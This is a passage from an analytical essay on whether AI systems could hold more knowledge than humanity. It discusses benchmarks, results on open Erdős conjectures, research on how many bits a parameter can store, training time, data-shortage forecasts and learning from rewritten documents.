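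Scores can understate the knowledge of models that often decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, so Sonnet 4 may well know as much but guess less. Li treats the results of such cautious models, including the later Claude Opus models, as lower bounds.

The work also has a single author, and its first version had serious faults. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the top commercial models from about 10 trillion parameters to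 about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that the release had been premature. Sturb and LawrenceC found no progress at a fixed size in any variation they tried, which makes that result a good deal more trustworthy than the size estimates.

Recall of names and dates is also a poor measure of expertise. An excellent cardiologist may not know when a journal was founded. But the effect of repetition probably carries over to scientific findings. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 59% for computer scientists with at least 10,000 citations and 7% for those with fewer than 100. A model is likely to answer questions about a landmark heart-failure trial, which thousands of later papers describe, much more accurately than questions about a small trial that hardly anyone cited.

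A system with web search would find many of these answers, and they would count as accessible knowledge under Luuk's convention. The scores therefore understate how much such a system can access.

### What a perfect score would prove

A system that answered every question on all of these tests correctly would still not have shown that it knows more than humanity. Somebody had to know each answer to mark it, so a perfect score shows at most that the system matches the people who made the test on the questions they chose. The questions don't cover anything the system knows that those people don't, and the system loses a mark if it correctly disagrees with an official answer.

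Even a perfect score could miss a large gap. If a system correctly answers every question in a random sample of n, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For GPQA's 448 questions, that is 0.67%. If each question came from a different work, drawn at random from 285 million, the system could still not know 1.9 million of them. GPQA is far from a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

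One verified solution to an open problem proves that an AI system has added to human knowledge, which is why Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats recent results in mathematics as showing that AI systems can do this. But solving an open problem is almost no evidence of how much existing knowledge the system has.

### Questions nobody has answered

The research organisation Epoch AI assembled a test of this kind in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its 68 conjectures, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and which were still open in August. Thomas Bloom (a mathematician, not the economist of the chip study) runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of them unsolved at the time. He selected those he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level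 journal.

A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer can check every step, so a persuasive argument with a gap in it fails. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. These conditions are fixed because, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, AI companies announce successes without saying how many attempts failed, what they cost or how much people helped.

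A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but its whole run, including failed attempts, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

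| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Repeated attempts clearly helped with some problems, but Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes breakthroughs by AI as "real but still fairly uncommon".

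They have become more common since. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page for the test, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved, whether by humans or machines. Many of the solutions arrived together in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. The 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because the outside work had no fixed budget.

The same model did far better on problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, an Epoch AI set of very hard problems of this kind. Scores on open problems are lower partly because the problems are harder and partly because the proofs must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked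 a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

The results also do not show that Astra is better than mathematicians. People had solved none of the 68 problems by August, but only because the set excludes every problem they had solved. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Silver, who wondered what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives. Silver guessed that extra money would not speed up their work much in the short term, since there are few mathematicians. Nobody has tested mathematicians on these 68 problems under those conditions.

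### A fair comparison with a team of specialists

GPQA's experts worked alone. If experts each knew 65% of the answers, independently of one another, and could always tell which of them was right, two together would answer 88% correctly and five would answer 99.5%. Real colleagues share training and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. But a system that scores 90% could outscore each expert and still score lower than a group of them.

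A test against collective expertise would therefore match each question with the right specialists. A question about arrhythmia would go to electrophysiologists, and one linking arrhythmia to kidney function would go to a team that included a kidney specialist. The specialists would have days rather than minutes to answer, the same library and search tools as the AI system, and a reason to try hard. Referees would mark both sides' answers without knowing which side wrote them.

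The test should include two kinds of questions, all written after the system's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. New questions about old findings test what knowledge the system has. Questions about new, unpublished findings test whether it can work out the answer. The two scores should be reported separately, because a high score on the second kind could hide poor knowledge of the literature.

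Parts of this design already exist. First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, thirty referees marked 39 submissions from four AI systems as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. *The Singularity Gate* extends the idea to the sciences by requiring a model to predict, without web search, the content of a surprising finding that appeared after its training cutoff. These tests still need a team of specialists to attempt the same questions under the same conditions.

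The likely obstacle is the amount of specialists' time needed. If three cardiologists each spent two days on every question, a 300-question test would take 1,800 working days, or about eight years of one person's time, before any marking. A score of 80% on that test would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. To address the collective threshold, the specialists would also have to contribute questions from unwritten knowledge, though no written test can cover manual skill.

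### Which thresholds the evidence supports

People still produce most new results in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some authors may not disclose their use, so the true shares could be higher.

An AI system that is strong in one field is not necessarily strong in another. On Epoch AI's combined indices, GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics, at 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Astra trailed the leader by far more in professional tax work. *DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, consists of 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, and Astra in 4.8%. An attempt had to meet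 95% of the marking criteria to pass, and a human score under the same rule would make these figures easier to interpret.

| Field | Specialist threshold | Discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | probably met for problems with known answers | not met, though AI has settled important open problems |
| Physics, chemistry, biology | plausible for exam questions; leading specialists untested | untested here |
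| Software engineering | no human comparison here | untested here |
| Tax | unlikely, given the low pass rates | not applicable |
| Cardiology | no comparison with leading cardiologists here | untested here |

The specialist threshold requires one system to succeed in every row, and the tax results make it unlikely that any current system does. The best available evidence on the collective threshold is indirect. Leading models still miss most tier 7 facts, even though people have written those facts down. None of these tests covers what experts know but have never recorded.

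## Calculating how fast a model can absorb written knowledge

A model may fail to learn a written fact because it has run out of room, or because it has met the fact too few times. Experiments have put numbers on both, and two formulas turn those numbers into an estimate:

parameters needed = facts × bits per fact ÷ bits per parameter

days of training = tokens in the collection × number of readings ÷ tokens read per day

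### From facts to bits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) count knowledge in pieces made of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The more values are possible, the more bits a piece contains. In their invented biographies, a birth date can fall in any of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so it has 67,200 possible values and contains 16 bits. A university major picked from a list of 100 contains 6.6 bits. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The city where the person works adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

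Scientific papers don't divide neatly into such pieces, so they can only be converted roughly, by length. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and the non-overlapping contents of English textbooks total at most 20.5 billion words, and believe they hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits a word. This ratio rests on their judgement rather than a measurement. The earlier figure of 7 trillion bits for 285 million scholarly works was based on five bits a word, enough to reproduce the wording. At 0.7 bits a word, the facts alone come to about 1 trillion bits. A system that has to know what the papers found, but not recite them, presumably needs closer to the lower figure.

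### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers usually measure capacity with invented material, because they know exactly how much information it contains and no model can already have been trained on it. Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, drawing the attributes at random and writing each one out with any of 50 sentence templates. They then trained models from scratch using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

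Models trained with 1,000 exposures to each fact stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or shape. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, in any wording, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages could expose a model to the name of the American capital a million times.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, measured by training models on random data. (This is not the Morris who wrote "Levels of AGI".) Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict the next token only from memory. As the researchers gave a model more sequences, the total it stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per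 parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, since training may miss the best possible set of parameters.

Results with real facts were less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to supply a value, such as the founding date, from a company's name, using a commercial table of company records with 10 million rows and 22 fields. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn while still getting 95% of them right. Capacity rose linearly with model size, both for the company records and for facts from Wikidata. Extrapolating from the Wikidata results, they estimated that memorising all 15 billion of its facts would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the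 data. This is far beyond the range they tested, since their largest model had half a billion parameters.

An October 2026 paper seems at first to overturn these results. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training more thoroughly than earlier researchers and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

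width = 2.756 × ln(facts + 80.6) − 10.09

For the largest set, the network's processing layers had 4,617 parameters, or one for every 11 facts. But the network also needed a table with a row for each of 16,643 names and relations, and that table held 99% of its parameters. With the table included, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on sets of 1,560 facts or more, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

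Basareh and colleagues' own total doesn't support their suggestion that large language models may have substantially more room for knowledge than earlier studies indicated. A commercial model's vocabulary is fixed, so the table doesn't grow with the number of facts. The researchers did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds in that case.

### Why the figures differ

| Experiment | Material | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
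|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | about 250 or more | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | up to 40,000 | 2.04–2.19 |
| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata | 100 | about 0.4 |

The last figure was converted by assuming that each Wikidata fact takes 27 bits, enough to identify one item among 134 million.

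The estimates differ partly because of how many times the models were trained on the same data. Lu and colleagues' estimate allows only 100 passes through the data, but in their tests capacity kept rising until about 1,000. Morris and colleagues found a similar shortfall with their largest dataset, of eight million sequences. Each sequence appeared only about 256 times during training, and the model stored little more than half its usual amount.

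The measured capacity also depends on how partial knowledge is scored. If a model has narrowed a token down from 2,048 options to two, it has stored 10 of the 11 bits, and Morris and colleagues count those 10 bits. Lu and colleagues count a half-remembered founding date as wrong. The type of material probably also affects the result, because a model can store a random sequence in one fixed order, whereas a fact about a person is useful only if the model can produce it in answer to a question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the Morris method with random labels in place of random sequences and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

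A reasonable estimate is 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear often in the training data and 1 bit for rarer ones. Li gives a range of 2 to 4 bits in the background to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. At 2 bits, storing the facts in the scholarly record would take half a trillion parameters, and storing its full wording would take about 3.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so a current system has room for the facts, although they share that space with everything else in the training data. Storing what experts remember would take 15 trillion parameters, based on the middle estimate of 3 × 10¹³ bits, even if someone had written it all down.

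### Why one reading teaches little

Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and later steps may undo the change. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into a model's training at intervals. The model's grasp of a fact improved at each exposure and then decayed. Lu and colleagues found that facts learned later overwrite earlier ones, which affects rare facts most because they don't reappear soon enough. With fewer than about 35 passes, their models memorised almost nothing accurately.

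Irrelevant text makes this worse. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures and 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much like a web page's domain name, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

A model may also learn a fact in only one direction. If its training text says who heads a company, the model may be unable to name the company when given the person. Lu and colleagues found that learning such a fact in both directions took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts.

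The effect on new material is severe. For *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) invented 23 companies, with product catalogues and financial reports, and wrote 690 open-ended questions about them. After training on the documents, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 4.2% correctly. People can learn well from a 100,000-token handbook that states everything once, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, but language models learn poorly from one.

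### Rewriting documents so that a model learns them

The usual remedy is for a language model to rewrite each document many times before training. Simply rephrasing every document a hundred times raised the score on the invented companies to only 17.7%. Synthetic continued pretraining, a method discussed in Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reached 53.5%. In this method, a language model picks out entities in a document, such as people and products, then writes new passages about pairs or triplets of them. Ovadia and colleagues' own method, which extracts every fact, rephrases it several times and turns each version into an instruction with its answer, reached 81.8%.

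The model forgot some of what it already knew when it learned new material. After training on a set of news articles with Ovadia and colleagues' method, it scored 67.0% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, down from 70.1%.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study. Given a document, the model first proposes ways to study it, such as drawing up a timeline, inventing an analogy or linking a fact to what it already knows. It then applies each one to produce training text. They compared the options on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 4 billion words of generated text for each, using SimpleWikiQA, which asks obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which asks about company filings.

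| Treatment | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| No further training, right document supplied | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Generating more paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document. With Active Reading, results were still improving at 4 billion words.

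Recall also fell substantially when the researchers added 16 times as many documents to the SimpleWikiQA set, which makes up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. They recovered it by making each training step change the parameters much more, and by mixing in more ordinary pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities. They then turned all six million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens of study material. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for 16 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks together, so lack of room may not have limited the smaller model.

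More varied text might help only because there is more of it, so Lee and colleagues held the number of tokens constant. They took 36 recent documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) and rewrote each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, which they call "auxiliary views". In the setup closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. It scored 37.2% after training on the originals, 37.5% after paraphrases, and 42.3% after auxiliary views alone. On questions that required an inference, auxiliary views raised its score from 41.3% to 50.9%, while the originals and paraphrases hardly helped.

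These gains are modest, and the model still got most of the factual questions wrong. But the advantage grew with model size. It may also help explain why models recall much-cited work better, since editorials, lecture notes and patient leaflets already provide auxiliary views of a landmark trial.

### Reading for ninety days

The remaining input is reading speed. The example below uses round figures close to those of current systems.

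| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | assumed; DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion |
| Bits per parameter | 2 | measured, but in small models with invented facts |
| Tokens read | 30 trillion | assumed; DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 33 trillion |
| Length of training | 90 days | assumed |
| Words per token | 0.75 | approximate; varies with the model |
| Human reading speed | 250 words a minute | assumed |

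Training sets differ a good deal in size. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model released this year, but its tokens are unusually long, so the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with other models' tokenizers.

A model that reads 30 trillion tokens in 90 days reads 333 billion a day, or about 2.9 million words a second. A person reads about four words a second, so the model is roughly 700,000 times as fast. The person would need 171,000 years without a break to read the same 22.5 trillion words.

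The speed depends on how many chips a developer can afford. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. If we also assume that a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a model that used all trillion parameters for every token would need about 58,000 chips to keep up this pace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and a model like that would need about 2,800. Using fewer parameters per token would only slightly reduce how much the model can store, if Allen-Zhu and Li's results carry over. In their tests, models that used all their parameters stored only 1.3 times as much as models that used 8.8% of them at a time.

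Now suppose that the developers had the full text of all 285 million scholarly works, at 5,000 words each. That is 1.9 trillion tokens.

| Readings of each work | Tokens | Time at 333 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 trillion | 6 days |
| 10 | 19 trillion | 57 days |
| 100 | 190 trillion | 1.6 years |
| 167 | 317 trillion | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1,900 trillion | 16 years |

The row for 167 readings uses the ratio from the Active Reading experiment, which turned about 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia into a trillion tokens of study material. The row doesn't include the time needed to generate that material.

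The lower rows overestimate the time needed to learn findings that many papers repeat, since one pass through the literature exposes a model to those hundreds of times. They apply to results that appear in a single paper, and developers could save time by repeating only these. More chips would shorten the time in every row, but only up to a point, because each adjustment of the parameters starts from the result of the one before. With ten times as many chips and no slowdown from this serial work, 100 readings would take 57 days.

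Keeping up with new works afterwards would take less time. The 11 million works that people add each year come to 73 billion tokens. The model in the example could read them once in about five hours and 100 times in 22 days.

### How people learn from less text

Children learn a language from far fewer words than a model needs. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million for someone of college age. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on roughly 25 trillion words, 250,000 times as many as the 13-year-old encountered and 70,000 times as many as the college-age person.

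The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this gap better training could close. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates the smaller limit with a child's first two to five years of language. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may make at most 10 passes through the data but may use unlimited computing. The smaller track's 2025 winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers changed which words they hid during training.

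Other BabyLM work has borrowed directly from human learners. The fleeting-memory paper found that models learned language better when their memory for recent words faded, as a person's does. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard at home. The amount of speech mattered, and so did its quality, including how much the adults and children interacted.

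BLiMP, one of the main BabyLM tests, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. A model that does well after training on 100 million words has learned grammar efficiently, but grammar recurs in every sentence, so the score is weak evidence about how many readings a model needs to learn the result of a small drug trial. Children also see, touch and act on the things people are talking about, so a word count understates how much information they can learn from.

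The gap is much smaller when measured by information retained per word. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person reading 250 words a minute retains about 0.5 bits a word, before later forgetting. If training filled the example model completely, it would store 2 trillion bits from 22.5 trillion words, or about 0.09 bits a word. On these figures, a person retains only five or six times as much per word as the model, which still stores information about 130,000 times as fast. The two comparisons differ because most of what a model reads is about subjects that no child hears discussed. If developers made models more sample-efficient, the number of readings in the table would fall.

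### When looking a document up is enough

A system that can search doesn't have to memorise everything. Lu and colleagues conclude from their Wikidata estimate that storing all public facts in a model's parameters is "almost implausible" with ordinary pretraining. They recommend retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

In the Active Reading table, giving the untrained model the right document worked as well as Active Reading training on SimpleWikiQA and much better on FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama given the right document scored 90.6% on SimpleWikiQA and 57.4% on FinanceBench. But the researchers chose the documents, so these scores show how well retrieval works when the search always succeeds.

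Looking things up works best when the question contains the search terms and one document contains the answer. A cardiologist who asks for the dose used in a named trial is better off with the paper than with a model's memory of it, and can check the source. Looking things up also suits facts that change often, because editing a database is quicker than retraining a model.

Search is less of a substitute for study when the reader needs background knowledge to understand the results. Ovadia and colleagues tested Llama on questions that can be answered only by combining several news articles. It scored 22.4% from memory and 70.7% when given the right articles. After training on facts from the articles, it scored 56.5% without them and 80.0% with them, so training helped even when the articles were supplied.

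The larger loss is missed connections between distant fields. In an invented example, a kidney journal reports that a certain protein traps potassium in cells, and a cardiology journal reports an unexplained arrhythmia in patients with too much of that protein. Someone who knew both results might see an explanation. A system that searches for papers on arrhythmia will find the cardiology paper and have no reason to look for the kidney paper.

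Memorising both papers would not guarantee that a model connects them either. Lu and colleagues trained models on individual facts and on facts that could be derived from pairs of them, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. The models used as much room for the derived facts as for unrelated ones, apparently without making use of the link. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to combine stored facts depends on how much it was exposed to them in training. Its small models were trained on the same 60 million tokens about 650 times.

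A system could instead compare papers systematically. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens of input, enough for about 150 papers at once. But 285 million works form 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and reading every pair at 333 billion tokens a day would take more than four million years. A practical search would reduce each paper to a few lines and compare only papers with something in common. Whoever decides what counts as "in common" then has to anticipate the kinds of connection that might turn up.

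## Finding what the training data leave out

A model that reads 333 billion tokens a day still learns nothing about a skill that is missing from its training data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), senior research fellow Tom Davidson divides possible shortages of training data into three kinds, following a suggestion by Herbie Bradley. A gap in quantity means that developers need more data of a kind they already have. A gap in quality means that they have examples of a skill, but not from people who are really good at it. A gap in coverage means that the data don't include the skill at all. For instance, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show anyone building one.

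Training data on cardiology would have a gap in quantity if they included too few case reports, and a gap in quality if students had written most of them. The data leave out the feel of a catheter against a vessel wall altogether, and more case reports will not supply it.

### How long public text will last

The best-known forecast of a shortage comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the paper under the same title and moved the median date to 2028. They estimate the supply from the size of the searchable web:

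stock = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token × usable share × gain from rereading

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Share good enough for training | none given | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from reading the text several times | none given | 3 to 5 times |

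Multiplying the central values of the first three inputs gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combine the full ranges and get a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most web text is too poor to use, and in one experiment they cite, a model performed best when trained on only a tenth of it. If a fifth is usable and training on it repeatedly triples its value, the 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion, their headline estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

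The demand estimate averages two projections. One extends the past trend in training sets, which grew 2.4-fold a year and reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. The other starts from the computing power that developers are likely to have and assumes about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that produces the best model for a fixed amount of computing. Demand catches up with supply in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

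Developers often overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than that ratio implies, because a small model takes less computing to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same training computing, which brings the date forward to 2027. Using a hundred times as many requires ten times the text and would have used up the stock by 2025.

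The 2022 forecast failed because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that training on carefully filtered web pages could produce a better model than training on curated collections, and that repeating the same text during training could also help.

Since the revision, training sets have grown more slowly than the trend, at least where developers publish the figures. The trend implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. Growth from 33 trillion to 300 trillion would take two and a half years at 2.4-fold a year, or nearly four at 1.8-fold, the rate of the rise from 10 trillion to 33 trillion. Both dates fall within the forecast's interval, but one open model is weak evidence, and developers did not disclose the training sets of GPT-4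 or Gemini Ultra. Davidson believes that the shortage is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that reinforcement learning has so far kept overall progress going.

A shortage of web text would not prevent a system from learning the published literature. The 285 million scholarly works contain about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 2% of the usable web text before any rereading. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, the size needed to store experts' memories. If text ran out, developers could still improve their models by enlarging them. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains could match those from up to 100 times more computing before levelling off.

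Other supplies of text are less promising. Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate their users' privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues expect it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would add 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Reading the same text again

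Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly rereading loses its value. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens four times and ends up as good as a model that read 3.1 billion different tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.1 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token. In general,

value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) ÷ repeated tokens

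In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on the same web text up to 16 times, a token on its second reading was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five readings in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten readings in those trained on 300.

These results support the Epoch AI forecast's assumption that rereading text yields a three- to fivefold gain. If each repeat is worth half as much as the first reading, four readings are worth 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, readings of fresh text, and ten are worth 5.5.

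Eventually rereading does harm, because the model fits the quirks of the text it has seen and gets worse at predicting other text. In the simplest version of the rule that Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted to hundreds of models,

extra loss = P × extra readings × parameters ÷ unique tokens

where P is a constant that depends on the training method. Their most detailed version fits better, and in it each further reading does more damage than the one before. Larger models suffer more when the amount of text stays the same. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of readings fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Better methods help. Lovelace and colleagues reduced P by about 70% with strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. But a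 model with a trillion parameters is 500 times as large as any that either team tested.

Text can lose half its value after five readings even though models need 100 to 1,000 exposures to store a fact, because Chai and Xiong measured how well a model predicts text it has never seen, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well it recalls particular facts. A model may recite the result of a heart-failure trial more and more reliably while its general ability declines. A hundred readings of the scholarly record would be several times as much text as a current model reads in total, so the damage to its general ability could be considerable.

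Repeating data does less harm in some later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 examples of step-by-step reasoning with one pass over a larger set, for the same amount of training. Repetition caused less forgetting of general knowledge and could be the better strategy even when more examples were available.

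### Rewriting text to make more of it

Synthetic data can also stretch a limited supply of text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, along with up to 32 new versions of each document written by Llama 3.1 8B. Their baseline was the best model they could train on the originals alone, repeating the text as many times as helped. They then estimated how much more original text the baseline would have needed to match the model trained with the new versions.

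Adding the 32 rewrites as separate documents helped as much as having 1.48 times as much text, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. Joining all the versions of a document end to end into a "megadoc" raised the figure to 1.64. The best method split the original into pieces and inserted a short explanation of how each piece led to the next, which raised it to 1.80. The advantage of megadocs over separate rewrites grew with the number of rewrites.

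If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, an increase of 1.8 times postpones the shortage by only eight months. It is also uncertain whether the increase would hold at larger scales. The model that wrote the new versions was far more capable than the one that learned from them, and some of the gain may have come from the writing model's greater knowledge. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since a model five times as large as the one that learned from the rewrites benefited even more from them.

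Rewriting a paper on heart failure helps a model learn what the paper reports, but it adds no data from new patients. If the new version contains a finding that the original lacks, the writer either inferred it or made it up. In mathematics, a program can check such findings. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from an AI news site, describes how an AI system can generate many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. Cardiology has no equally quick check, so synthetic data there mostly just increases the amount of training data.

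### Paying experts for better examples

AI companies usually remedy poor examples by hiring people who can produce good ones. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its training data. At that rate, 100 bankers working 1,000 hours each would earn $15 million in total. Mercor, a marketplace where AI companies hire such experts, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, though that includes its own margin and less specialised work.

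At these prices, developers could afford to do the same for hundreds of professions. But the method depends on finding people who are better than the model, so it cannot supply examples beyond what the best people can do.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

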